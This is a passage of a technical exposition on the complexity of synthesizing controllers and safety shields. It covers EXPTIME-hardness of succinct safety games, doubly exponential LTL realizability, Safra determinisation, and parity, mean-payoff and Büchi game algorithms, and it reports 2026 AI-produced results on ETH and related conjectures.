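The bound is sharper if we measure a game's size g by its number of gates and variables instead of the length of its description. The circuit for the argument about the table counts down the row number, shifts the column number, applies the machine's rules and looks up one symbol of the input. For an input of length m, this takes at most C · m gates and variables, for some constant C. An algorithm that solved every game of size g in 2^(cg) steps, with c below 1/C, would again solve L too quickly. The attractor algorithm takes at most 2^g steps times a polynomial. A better algorithm can therefore lower the constant in the exponent, but in the worst case the exponent must still grow in proportion to g.

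This bound is unconditional, so it would hold even if P were equal to NP or to PSPACE. Many other lower bounds are conditional, and some of them assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which every algorithm that tests the satisfiability of Boolean formulas with three literals per clause takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved this hypothesis, and *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that the company verified the result with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the hypothesis is false, bounds that rely on it lose their support, but the bound for succinct safety games is unaffected.

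### What the adversary adds

Engineers often face two easier problems about the same circuits, both PSPACE-complete. One is checking a controller they already have. Connecting its circuit to the controllable inputs leaves only the environment with choices, so the controller is safe if the environment can never turn on BAD. The other is finding one safe path through the states when they know exactly how the environment will behave.

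They need little memory because a path can be followed one state at a time. A nondeterministic program guesses the next inputs, computes the next state and discards the previous one. It can stop after 2^n steps, since a longer path must repeat a state. A theorem of Savitch, which Chandra and colleagues cite, removes the guessing. To test whether a path of at most 2^n steps leads from state a to state b, a program tries every state as a midpoint and tests the two halves in the same way, one after the other, reusing the memory. With 60 latches there are 60 levels of halving, and storing three states on each level takes 10,800 bits. Storing one bit for each of the 2^60 states would take 144 petabytes. Saving this memory makes the procedure much slower, because it may test single steps up to 2^3660 times.

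PSPACE-hardness follows from applying the reduction above to a deterministic machine with polynomial memory. Such a machine makes no choices, so the circuit has no inputs. Predicting whether a circuit without inputs will ever turn on BAD is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and letting one player choose inputs makes it no harder.

Adding an opposing player changes the logical form of the question. Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, note that checking a finished system needs only existential quantification, while synthesis requires alternating quantifiers. Checking a controller means asking whether some inputs u₁, u₂, u₃, … lead to an error, and a single sequence answers the question. In the game, the question is whether there is a u₁ such that for every c₁ there is a u₂ such that for every c₂, and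 so on. The answer is a tree that branches at every response of the system. Savitch's midpoints don't help, because different responses can lead to different states halfway through.

Besides an adversary, EXPTIME-hardness requires plays that can last more than polynomially many rounds. If every play ends within polynomially many rounds, a program can explore the game tree one branch at a time and store only the current branch, which takes polynomial memory. Goldberg (2022), in *PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs*, gives the example of Geography, in which two players take turns moving along the edges of a graph to a vertex that neither has visited, so the game must end once they run out of vertices. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 19* places Othello among the PSPACE-complete games because every move fills a square, and contrasts it with games like checkers, where the number of moves can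 be exponential.

For circuits, the question "can an error occur?" has the following complexity.

| Who chooses the inputs | Within polynomially many rounds | At any time |
|---|---|---|
| The environment alone | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The environment against the system | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

A designer can therefore move the problem to an easier complexity class by guarding only against errors within a fixed number of rounds. Whether this is enough depends on the plant. In the small tank with a capacity of 8, whenever the environment can force an error, it can do so within three steps. In the game about the table, the environment may need 2^60 rounds, and a shield that looks a thousand rounds ahead would not detect the danger.

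Nobody has proved that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, so the claim that the adversary makes the problem harder is still a conjecture. It is proved only that the game has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas checking a finished controller would have one if P were equal to PSPACE. Recent progress has not settled whether PSPACE and EXPTIME differ. In November 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes that P versus NP is still open.

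### A theorem about all circuits, not about one plant

Chess on the usual board is a finite game. The EXPTIME-completeness result that *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* lists for chess is about a generalised version on n by n boards, and it describes how the difficulty grows with n.

Likewise, the theorem about shields covers all circuits and does not show that any particular robot or chemical plant is a hard case. The circuits in its proof simulate exponentially long computations and do not resemble anything an engineer would build.

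Hard games also occur outside such artificial circuits, in specifications with deadlines. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)* (2023) proves that games with countdown timers are also EXPTIME-complete. One of its examples is a printer that must warm up for at least 9 time steps and finish its job after at most 299. A timer that counts to 299 needs nine bits, so a specification with a dozen such timers needs more than a hundred. The printer game may be easy to solve, but a tool that accepts every specification of this kind will be given some that are hard.

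A failed computation does not show that a plant is hard. Brorholt and colleagues gave up on computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, but they computed a shield for a single car in 6.5 seconds and could reuse it for every agent in a row of ten. Separate shields may block some moves that a joint shield would allow. They work because each car's shield can assume that the car behind will not crash into it, and circuits in general do not support such an assumption. Solvers based on binary decision diagrams or satisfiability testing also depend on regularities in their inputs, and the theorem implies that some circuits have none that these solvers can use.

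## Why does synthesis from temporal logic take doubly exponential time?

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) describes which infinite behaviours are acceptable, but not what a controller has to remember to produce one, so the synthesis algorithm has to work that out. For a formula of length n, the controller may need exponentially many bits of memory, and therefore doubly exponentially many states. A circuit, by contrast, describes a game one step at a time, and its latches store everything a player needs to know about the past. A circuit of length n has at most n latches.

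### What an LTL formula means

An LTL formula combines Boolean variables with "not", "and" and "or" and with two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). It is true or false at each position of an infinite sequence that gives every variable a value at every position. Xψ holds at a position if ψ holds at the next one. ψ U χ holds at a position if χ holds there or at some later position, and ψ holds at every position from the current one until just before that. The other temporal operators are abbreviations, such as Fψ ("eventually ψ") for true U ψ and Gψ ("always ψ") for ¬F¬ψ. A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position.

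Bohy, Bruyère and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives*, specify a server that shares one resource between two clients. Client 1 sends requests with the signal r₁, and the server answers with a waiting signal w₁ and a grant g₁. Client 2 has the same three signals. The requirements are

- G(r₁ → X(w₁ U g₁)): after a request from client 1, the waiting signal stays on until the grant, which must come,
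- G(r₂ → X(w₂ U g₂)): the same for client 2,
- G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂): the server never grants both requests at once.

A server that grants the resource to each client in turn, whether or not any client has requested it, meets all three. Bohy and colleagues remark that the designer may not have intended such a server.

As in the circuit games, the environment first sets some of the variables in each step (the inputs), and the system then sets the others (the outputs). The formula is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever inputs the environment chooses, which is a stronger requirement than having one sequence that satisfies it. Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, give two similar formulas with p as the input and q as the output. The formula q ∧ G(p ↔ Xq) is realizable, because the system can turn q on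 in the first step and afterwards repeat the previous value of p. The formula q ∧ G(Xp ↔ q) is not realizable, because each output would have to match the next input, and the environment can turn p off in the second step, after the system has turned q on. Pnueli says such specifications require clairvoyance.

Adding an assumption about the environment can make an unrealizable formula realizable. Filiot, Jin and Raskin give an example in *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*. The system controls p and has to satisfy p U q, which is unrealizable because the environment may never turn q on. The weaker formula Fq → (p U q) assumes that q eventually holds, and the system can satisfy it by keeping p on.

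A formula with no inputs is realizable exactly when some sequence satisfies it, and deciding this is PSPACE-complete. Realizability with inputs is 2EXPTIME-complete, so an adversary who chooses the inputs provably makes the problem harder, which no one has proved for circuits.

### From the formula to a game

Vardi, in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, a talk from 2018, lays out the standard algorithm in three stages.

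The first stage turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the sequence step by step. The automaton is nondeterministic, so it may have several possible next states and therefore several runs on the same sequence. Some of its states are marked, and it accepts a sequence if at least one run visits marked states infinitely often. Automata with this acceptance rule are called Büchi automata.

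In the translation that Vardi and Pierre Wolper published in 1983, each state is a set of subformulas that must hold from the current position onwards. If a set contains Xψ, the next set must contain ψ. If it contains ψ U χ, either χ holds now, or ψ holds now and the next set contains ψ U χ again. The marks exclude runs that take the second option forever. A formula with n subformulas has 2^n such sets, and keeping track of the unfinished "until" subformulas multiplies this number by at most about n. The automaton therefore has 2^O(n) states, meaning at most 2^(cn) for some constant c.

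The second stage makes the automaton deterministic, so that each state has exactly one next state for each combination of inputs and outputs. Shmuel Safra's 1988 construction turns a Büchi automaton with N states into a deterministic parity automaton with N^O(N) states. Each state of a parity automaton has a number, and the automaton accepts a sequence if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

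In the third stage, the two players move the deterministic automaton from state to state by choosing inputs and outputs, and the system wins if the automaton accepts. This is a parity game, and even simple algorithms solve a parity game in M^O(d) steps when it has M positions labeled with d different numbers.

| Stage | Size for a formula of length n |
|---|---|
| Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | N = 2^O(n) states |
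| Deterministic parity automaton | N^O(N) = 2^(2^O(n)) states, O(N) different numbers |
| Solving the parity game | 2^(2^O(n)) steps |

The second row follows from rewriting N^O(N) as 2^O(N log N). Since log N is O(n), the exponent is at most n · 2^O(n), which is again 2^O(n). In the third row, the solver raises a doubly exponential number to an exponential power. This multiplies the exponent 2^O(n) by another 2^O(n), so solving the game does not add a third exponential. *On Dependent Variables in Reactive Synthesis* (2024) gives the total time as O(2^(n·2^n)), where n is the number of subformulas.

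Most formulas stay far below this bound. For example, the water tank's rule that a valve must stay closed for two more seconds after closing has nine subformulas. For n = 9, the number 2^(n·2^n) has almost 1,400 digits, but a deterministic automaton for the rule needs only five states: the valve is open, it has just closed and must stay closed for two more seconds, it must stay closed for one more second, it is closed and may open, or the system has broken the rule.

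### Why the game needs a deterministic automaton

The second exponential appears when the algorithm makes the automaton deterministic. Playing the game on the nondeterministic automaton instead can give the wrong answer, because one of the players would have to choose between its possible next states during the play. Suppose the environment controls p and the formula is FGp ∨ GF¬p, meaning that p eventually stays on or is off infinitely often. Every sequence satisfies this formula, so every controller realizes it. A natural automaton for it branches in the first step to check one half or the other. Whichever player chooses the branch, the environment can then falsify the chosen half. Vardi describes nondeterministic automata as having perfect foresight, which strategies lack. The position in the game must therefore depend only on what has already happened.

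For finite sequences, it is enough to track the set of states the automaton could currently be in. An automaton with N states has 2^N such sets. For infinite sequences, this set is not enough. For example, an automaton for FGp can have a waiting state a and a marked state b. It can stay in a at every step or move to b at any step where p is on, and a run in b ends as soon as p is off. The set of possible states is {a, b} after each step with p on and {a} after each step with p off. The set {a, b} therefore occurs infinitely often both when p stays on forever, which the automaton should accept, and when p alternates between on and off, which it should reject. The set does not record whether the run now in b has been there for a long time or has just arrived.

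No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy FGp, whereas a parity automaton with two states does. Its state is numbered 0 after a step with p on and 1 after a step with p off, so the largest number that occurs infinitely often is 0 exactly if p eventually stays on. Safra's construction handles the general case, using as states coloured trees of sets that record which runs have continued. These trees make the automaton large and awkward to store. Vardi cites a 2005 experiment by Althoff, Thomas and Wallmeier in which a nondeterministic automaton with 9 states became a deterministic one with 1,059,057.

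Infinite runs make the complicated trees necessary, but they don't cause the second exponential. Finite plays need only plain sets of states, yet realizability is still 2EXPTIME-complete for them, as Artale, Geatti and colleagues report in *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*.

Several later methods avoid Safra's trees. Filiot and colleagues build a nondeterministic automaton with N states for the negated formula, then look for a controller on whose behaviour no run visits marked states more than K times. The algorithm only has to record, for each automaton state, the largest number of marked visits among the runs currently in that state. This gives a safety game with about (K + 2)^N positions, which the attractor algorithm can solve. The K guaranteed to suffice is doubly exponential in n, so the worst case stays doubly exponential. But one can try K = 0,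 1, 2 and so on until the system wins, while running the same search for the environment in case the formula is unrealizable. In all of Filiot and colleagues' experiments, one of the two searches succeeded with K below 3. However, a shield built for a small K may block behaviour that a larger K would allow.

### Forcing the system to write out a computation

Every method for synthesis from temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Rosner's proof of this uses alternating Turing machines, like the proof for circuits, but gives them exponentially many memory cells. Such machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. Let M be one of these machines, using 2^m cells on input x, where m is polynomial in the length of x. The circuit construction would be exponentially long because it would need latches for every cell. The temporal logic formula must have polynomial length,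 so it is too short to mention every cell. Instead, it requires the system to write out the tape over time.

In each step the system outputs one cell as m address bits a₁, …, aₘ and the cell's content z, encoded as in the circuit. A configuration takes 2^m steps, one for each address from 0 to 2^m − 1, and the next configuration follows immediately. An extra output e is on exactly at the last address. At the start of each configuration the environment supplies one bit and the system another, and the system repeats both bits at every cell of that configuration. The system's bit selects the successor if the control state is existential, and the environment's bit selects it if the control state is universal.

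Most of the rules are easy to write in polynomial length:

- the addresses start at 0, go up by one in each step and return to 0 after the last,
- the first configuration contains x, followed by blanks,
- the two choice bits stay the same throughout a configuration,
- an accepting control state eventually appears.

The remaining rule is that each configuration follows from the one before. As before, a cell's content depends on the same cell and its two neighbours in the previous configuration. These cells are now about 2^m steps away, so reaching them with the operator X would take about 2^m copies of it. The operator U can cover any distance, but something must mark where it stops.

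The environment provides this sign. It has a flag f, which it may raise once, in the step after the cell that it wants to check. The flagged cell is therefore the one at which Xf holds. For a property ψ of a cell, define

N(ψ) = ¬e U (e ∧ X(¬e U (ψ ∧ Xf))).

The first "until" runs to the end of the current configuration. The second runs from the start of the next configuration to the flagged cell and cannot go past that configuration's last address. N(ψ) thus means that the flagged cell lies in the next configuration and has property ψ. The address comparison is then

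S = ((a₁ ∧ N(a₁)) ∨ (¬a₁ ∧ N(¬a₁))) ∧ … ∧ ((aₘ ∧ N(aₘ)) ∨ (¬aₘ ∧ N(¬aₘ))).

S holds at a cell exactly if the flagged cell is in the next configuration and has the same address. Since the environment raises only one flag, all the parts of S refer to the same cell. For each combination of three contents z₁, z₂ and z₃, the specification includes the rule

G((z₁ ∧ X(z₂ ∧ S) ∧ XXz₃) → XN(correct)),

where "correct" means that the flagged cell has the content that M's rules produce from z₁, z₂, z₃ and the choice bits. The two ends of the tape need small variants of this rule. The number of combinations depends on M but not on x, and S has m parts of fixed length, so these rules together have a length proportional to m. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) uses a similar encoding for a different problem and explains why the formula has to do the checking: a state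 machine that enforced the rules itself would need exponentially many states.

The complete specification requires all the rules to hold if the environment raises the flag at most once. If M accepts x, the system can satisfy the specification by writing out M's computation correctly and choosing a successor from which M accepts in each existential configuration.

Conversely, suppose the system has a winning strategy that, in some play without a flag, writes a wrong cell before reaching acceptance. Another environment behaves identically up to that cell and then raises the flag. The system cannot tell the two environments apart until it has written the cell, so it makes the same mistake, which now violates the formula. A winning strategy therefore writes only correct cells until it reaches acceptance, and it reaches acceptance whatever the environment chooses in universal configurations, so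 M accepts x.

The proof breaks down if the flag comes in the same step as the cell. The environment moves first, so the system would see the flag before writing. It could then write an accepting control state into the second configuration regardless of what M does. If it saw a flag, it would instead write the content that follows from the three earlier cells. The only check would then succeed, so the formula would be realizable even if M rejects x. When the flag comes one step later, the system must write every cell correctly because the environment could check any one of them.

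Every problem in 2EXPTIME therefore reduces to LTL realizability. The same calculation as for circuits shows, again without unproven assumptions, that for some ε > 0 every algorithm for realizability needs more than 2^(2^(n^ε)) steps on infinitely many formulas, where n is the length of the formula.

The doubly exponential lower bound holds even without "until" and "next". Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan prove it in *Playing Games with Boxes and Diamonds* for graph games whose winning conditions use only "always" and "eventually". They number the configurations modulo 3 so that a formula can single out the last two, and they let the adversary object at the end of any configuration. Checking a finished system against formulas of this kind is only NP-complete.

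### A controller that has to remember a set

A much simpler specification shows why the controller itself may have to be enormous. In each step the environment sends a word of n bits, w₁ to wₙ. At some point it also turns on a signal q. In that same step, the system must turn on the output y if the environment sent the current word in an earlier step, and leave y off otherwise.

Let "sent" stand for

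¬q ∧ Fq ∧ (w₁ ↔ F(q ∧ w₁)) ∧ … ∧ (wₙ ↔ F(q ∧ wₙ)).

If the environment asks only once, this holds at a position exactly if the question is still to come and the current word is the one it will ask about. The specification is

G(q → XG¬q) → (F sent ↔ F(q ∧ y)).

The first part of the formula is the assumption that there is only one question. The formula's length is proportional to n, and the formula is realizable because a controller can remember which words it has received.

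There are 2^n words and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of words. If a controller had fewer than 2^(2^n) states, two different sets would leave it in the same state. The environment could then query a word that is in only one of the two sets, and the controller would give the same answer in both cases, which is wrong in one of them. So every controller needs at least 2^(2^n) states, which is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. The same argument applies to every deterministic automaton for this formula, so no improvement on Safra's construction could remove the second exponential.

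A formula can also force the controller to have many cycles. *Bounded Cycle Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Klein, 2016) starts from a formula whose controllers all contain a cycle of doubly exponential length, then adds a new input a and a new output b with the rule G(a ↔ Xb). The controller must now remember the last value of a, so each state on the cycle comes in two versions, and a cycle of length k turns into at least 2^k cycles. The number of cycles is then triply exponential in the length of the formula. Having many cycles makes a synthesized controller as hard to inspect by hand as having many states does.

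### Does the bound make synthesis useless?

Vardi summarises the standard objection as "2EXPTIME is a horrible complexity" and gives two replies: the bound concerns only the worst case, and the smallest controller may itself be doubly exponential in size, so "hand design cannot do better in the worst case".

There is good evidence for the first reply. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Synthesis of Trigger Properties*, point to MONA, a program that handles many specifications in a logic whose worst case exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. The small values of K that Filiot and colleagues found are further evidence, as is a component of the AMBA bus controller, a hardware benchmark. A standard synthesis tool produced a controller with 14 states for this component, but Finkbeiner and Klein report that a search for the smallest controller found one with 7. Schewe (2008) describes this kind of search,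 called bounded synthesis, in *Synthesis of Distributed Systems*. The amount of computation it needs depends on the size of the smallest controller.

These examples come from benchmark collections, so we cannot infer from them how often a new specification will be hard to synthesize from. Even an ordinary specification can require a difficult computation. The algorithm may build a huge deterministic automaton even when a small controller exists, and in one case an automaton with only 9 states produced a deterministic one with more than a million. Vardi concedes this point and calls the algorithmic side of the problem very challenging.

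The second reply presents the size of the controller as a consequence of the lower bound on time, but that bound alone does not imply it. If every realizable formula had a controller with at most exponentially many states, one could guess the controller and check it in nondeterministic exponential time. Nobody has proved that this class is less powerful than 2EXPTIME. The set-remembering example proves the bound on the number of states directly.

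However, the same example is easy to design by hand. For n = 20, a programmer can reserve an array of 1,048,576 bits (128 kilobytes), one per word, and write a few lines of code that set a bit when its word arrives and read a bit when the question comes. The state graph has 2^1,048,576 states, too many for any algorithm to list. So hand design can do far better than a method that builds the state graph, and Vardi's reply holds only if we measure a design by its number of states.

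No one knows whether every realizable formula has a program of exponential size, counting its memory. *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012) proves that if every one does, 2EXPTIME equals EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, because one could guess the program and check it. Such programs always exist if PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

Kupferman and Vardi also compare synthesis with verification, which engineers consider practical. Verification takes time linear in the size of the program, but the program may be much larger than the specification. If a specification forces the program to be doubly exponential in size, verifying the program takes as long as synthesizing it. This answers the objection that synthesis is impractical, but only for specifications of that kind. If a small controller exists, verifying it may take far less time than finding it. If the specification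 is unrealizable, there is no program to verify, but the synthesis algorithm still has to discover that none exists.

Engineers have made little use of synthesis partly because of its complexity. Another reason, according to *Safraless Compositional Synthesis*, is that the theory starts from one complete specification, whereas in practice engineers keep adding, dropping and changing requirements. This problem affects shields less because they cover only a few critical requirements.

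## Does a goal richer than safety make the game itself harder to solve?

The parity games built from an LTL formula have much larger graphs than a shield's safety game, and their goals, unlike a safety goal, concern what happens infinitely often. To see how much of the difficulty comes from the goal, we can take a graph with n states and m edges, listed in full, and change only the rule for winning.

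| Goal | The system wins if | Best known time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | the play never enters an unsafe state | O(m) |
| Reachability | the play enters a target state | O(m) |
| Büchi | the play visits target states infinitely often | O(n²) |
| Generalised Büchi | the play visits each of k target sets infinitely often | O(k · n²) |
| Parity | the largest number seen infinitely often is even | polynomial |
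| Mean-payoff | the long-run average of the weights on the edges is at least 0 | polynomial |
| Simple stochastic | the play reaches a target with probability above 1/2, where coin flips decide some moves | polynomial |

A reachability game is a safety game with the players' roles swapped, so the attractor algorithm solves both. The polynomial bounds in the last three rows date from November 2026.

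### Visiting a state again and again

In a Büchi game the system must visit a set B of target states infinitely often. One attractor computation is not enough, because a visit to B may leave the play in a place from which the system cannot force another. The classical algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Compute the system's attractor to B. From any state outside it, the environment can avoid B forever, so these states are lost.
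2. Compute the environment's attractor to the lost states, delete it from the graph and go back to step 1.

The algorithm stops when step 1 finds no lost states. The system can then keep forcing visits to B from every remaining state, so it wins from all of them. Each repetition takes O(m) time and deletes at least one state, so the total time is O(n · m).

In the small tank with a capacity of 8, suppose the system must also bring the level down to 3 or lower again and again. The level falls only when the valve is closed and the environment removes water. When the level is 4 or higher, the environment can keep it there by removing nothing, so step 1 finds that these states are lost. From a lower level, the environment drains the tank until the system has to open the valve, which happens at level 1 at the latest. The environment then removes nothing while the valve stays open for two steps,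 which raises the level from 1 to 5. So every state is lost, even those from which the system can keep the tank safe.

Krishnendu Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger lowered the time for Büchi games to O(n²) in 2012, which helps on graphs with many edges. A generalised Büchi game can be turned into an ordinary one by making k copies of the graph, one for each target set, and moving the play to the next copy whenever it visits the current copy's target set. The new graph has k · n states, so this takes time O(k² · n²). *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (Chatterjee, Dvořák, Henzinger and Loitzenbauer, 2016) reduced this to O(k · n²).

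### Parity games, from NP and coNP to quasipolynomial time

Büchi games are parity games with two numbers, 2 for the target states and 1 for the rest. The complexity of parity games with more numbers was a famous open problem for decades.

A player who can win a parity game can do so with a strategy that looks only at the current state, which is a list of one edge per state. To check a strategy for the system, a program deletes the system's other edges and tests whether the play can still reach a loop whose largest number is odd, which takes polynomial time. A winning strategy for the system is therefore a short proof that the system wins, and one for the environment is a short proof that the system loses. This puts the problem in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. An NP-complete problem in coNP would make the two classes equal, which most theorists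 doubt, so hardly anyone expected parity games to be NP-complete, though nobody had a polynomial algorithm for them either.

For years the best bound that depended only on n was n^O(√n). In 2017, *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, by Calude, Jain and colleagues, improved it to O(n^(log d + 6)), where d is how many different numbers the game uses. This bound is quasipolynomial, meaning its exponent grows only logarithmically.

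The algorithm turns the parity game into a reachability game by attaching a short summary of the past to each state. For a game with n states, the summary has about log₂ n entries. When entry i is in use, it stands for a chain of 2^i moments in the play such that the largest number between any two neighbouring moments is even. Two chains of equal length can merge into one of twice the length, like a carry in binary addition. The system's new goal is to complete a chain with more than n moments. Such a chain must contain some state twice, and the play between these two visits is a loop whose largest number is even.

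If the environment has a winning strategy that looks only at the current state, no such loop can occur, because the system could repeat it forever and win. If the system has a winning strategy, the chains keep growing until one is long enough. Gimbert and Ibsen-Jensen (2017) give a compact version of the proof in *A short proof of correctness of the quasi-polynomial time algorithm*. Each entry stores one of the d numbers or a blank, so there are at most (d + 1)^(log₂ n) summaries, up to a few extra factors of d + 1. The attractor algorithm then solves the enlarged game in time linear in the size of its graph.

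The improvement matters mostly for games with many different numbers. For 1,000 states and ten numbers, n^(log d + 6) is about 10^28, while the bound for an algorithm Marcin Jurdziński published in 2000 is d · m · (n/5)^5, or about 6 × 10^15 steps if the graph has 2,000 edges. Calude and colleagues also give a second bound, O(n^5 + 2^(d log d + 6d)), in which the power of n does not depend on d. This second bound is the useful one for LTL synthesis.

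### Averages, coin flips and the step to polynomial time

Any method for solving mean-payoff games also solves parity games. To convert a parity game with n states, each edge leaving a state numbered p is given the weight (−n)^p. If p is the largest number in a loop, at most n − 1 states in the loop have smaller numbers, and each contributes at most n^(p−1) in absolute value. The sum around the loop is therefore positive if p is even and negative if p is odd. Both players can again win with strategies that depend only on the current state, so the play ends up repeating such a loop, and the long-run average has the same sign as the loop's sum.

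For a long time, this translation did not help, because the standard algorithms for mean-payoff games take time proportional to n · m · W, where W is the largest weight. Here W can be n^d, which takes only about d · log n bits to write down but makes these algorithms far too slow. The methods behind the 2017 algorithm also did not appear to extend to mean-payoff games.

Simple stochastic games are at least as general. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 how to translate mean-payoff games into them, and Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, translate parity games directly, even if some of their states already flip coins. For a parity game without coins, the idea works as follows. Number the states from 1 to d. Whenever the play visits a state with number p, let it stop with probability

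x_p = (8n)^(p − d − 1),

in the target if p is even and in a losing state if p is odd. Chains of coin flips can produce these probabilities if we round 8n up to a power of two.

Suppose the system follows a winning strategy of the parity game. The play reaches a loop within n steps, and the probability that it stops before that is at most n · 1/(8n) = 1/8. Let p be the largest number in the loop, which must be even. Each smaller number has a stopping probability of at most x_p/(8n), so in every round the play is at least seven times as likely to stop because of p as because of all smaller numbers together. The play therefore stops in the losing state with probability at most 1/4. If the environment has the winning strategy, the play reaches the target with probability at most 1/4. Deciding whether the system can reach the target with probability above 1/2 therefore decides the parity game.

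*A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2015) still called it a long-standing open question whether mean-payoff games have a polynomial algorithm, even without coin flips. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) counts 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that they solve. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games among the results.

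These algorithms were the fastest known for less than two months. In late November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, meaning that both players always see the current state. These include simple stochastic games. Parity games and mean-payoff games can be translated into simple stochastic games in polynomial time, so both are in P.

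### Which polynomial? Lower bounds that need a conjecture

On a graph with n = 1,000,000 states, an algorithm that takes n steps finishes in a moment, one that takes n² steps can run for a good part of an hour, and one that takes n³ steps is infeasible. But nobody knows how to prove that a natural problem of this kind needs, for example, quadratic time. Researchers instead show that a faster algorithm would contradict a conjecture about some other problem. Chatterjee, Dvořák, Henzinger and Loitzenbauer did this for generalised Büchi games, using one conjecture for graphs with many edges and another for graphs with few.

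The conjecture for graphs with many edges concerns multiplying matrices of zeros and ones, or equivalently finding a triangle (three vertices with an edge between each pair) in a graph. To connect this to games, let H be a graph with r vertices, each of which has a neighbour. The game has a start state and four copies of the vertices of H. From the start, the environment moves to any vertex in copy 1, then along edges of H into copies 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and then back to the start. The system has no choices. For each vertex v, let the target set T_v consist of all vertices in copies 1 and 4 except the copies of v.

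The environment wins if it can stay out of some T_v from some point on. To do so, it must begin and end every round at v from then on, so the three edges in between form a triangle. The system therefore wins if and only if H has no triangle. The game has 4r + 1 states and r target sets. An algorithm that solved such games in time n^(3−ε), for some ε > 0, would therefore find triangles in time proportional to r^(3−ε).

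However, algorithms that find triangles this fast already exist. They use algebra to multiply matrices quickly, and Fortnow notes that OpenAI's October release includes a Lean-checked method that takes about n^2.25 steps. The conjecture is therefore only that no "combinatorial" algorithm, an informal term for one that avoids such algebra, runs in time n^(3−ε), so faster matrix multiplication does not contradict it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) does not contradict it either, because it disproves a group of related hypotheses by algebraic means and does not list this one among them. So O(k · n²) may be the best that attractor-like methods can do on graphs with many edges, but an algebraic algorithm for generalised Büchi games could still be faster.

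For graphs with few edges, the bound relies on a conjecture about the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N vectors, each with D entries that are 0 or 1, the problem is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about N² · D steps. Under the conjecture, no algorithm takes only N^(2−ε) steps for a fixed ε > 0, even if D is just a large multiple of log N.

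A short game encodes this problem. In each round, the environment picks a vector a from list A, and the system picks a coordinate where a has a 1. (If a has no 1s, it is orthogonal to every vector, which settles the problem.) The target set for each vector b in list B contains the coordinates where b has a 1.

- If a and b are orthogonal, the environment picks a in every round, and the play never visits the target set of b.
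- If no pair is orthogonal, the system goes through list B over and over. Whichever a the environment picks, it shares a 1 with the vector b whose turn it is, and the system picks that place.

The game's description, including the target sets, has length about N · D. An algorithm that solved generalised Büchi games in time L^(2−ε), where L is the length of the description, would therefore refute the conjecture. Quadratic time is also enough for these particular games. Every round returns to the start, so N attractor computations suffice to check that the system can force a visit to each target set from there.

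### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 2016 paper based its bound for graphs with few edges on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k such that testing whether a formula with v variables and k literals per clause is satisfiable takes at least 2^((1−ε)v) steps. The reduction to orthogonal vectors splits the variables into two halves and turns each of the 2^(v/2) assignments to a half into a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise. Two assignments, one to each half, together satisfy the formula exactly if their vectors are orthogonal. With N = 2^(v/2), an algorithm that solves orthogonal vectors in N^(2−ε) steps would therefore test the formula in about 2^((1−ε/2)v) steps, contradicting SETH.

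SETH fell in October 2026 together with the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). OpenAI's algorithm was one of two. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model found without human input and which also has a Lean-checked proof. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time for every fixed clause length as

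2^O(v · log log v / √(log v)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than v, which is enough to refute both hypotheses. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found a self-contained 18-page proof.

The lower bounds that assumed ETH or SETH may still be true. The faster algorithms for formulas do not give faster algorithms for games, because the reduction turns formulas into games, not games into formulas. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirms that the orthogonal vectors conjecture was still open in November 2026, and proves a version of it for circuits with a fixed number of layers, where the vectors have somewhat more than log N entries. This adds nothing new about games, since such circuits need more than polynomially many gates even to solve safety games.

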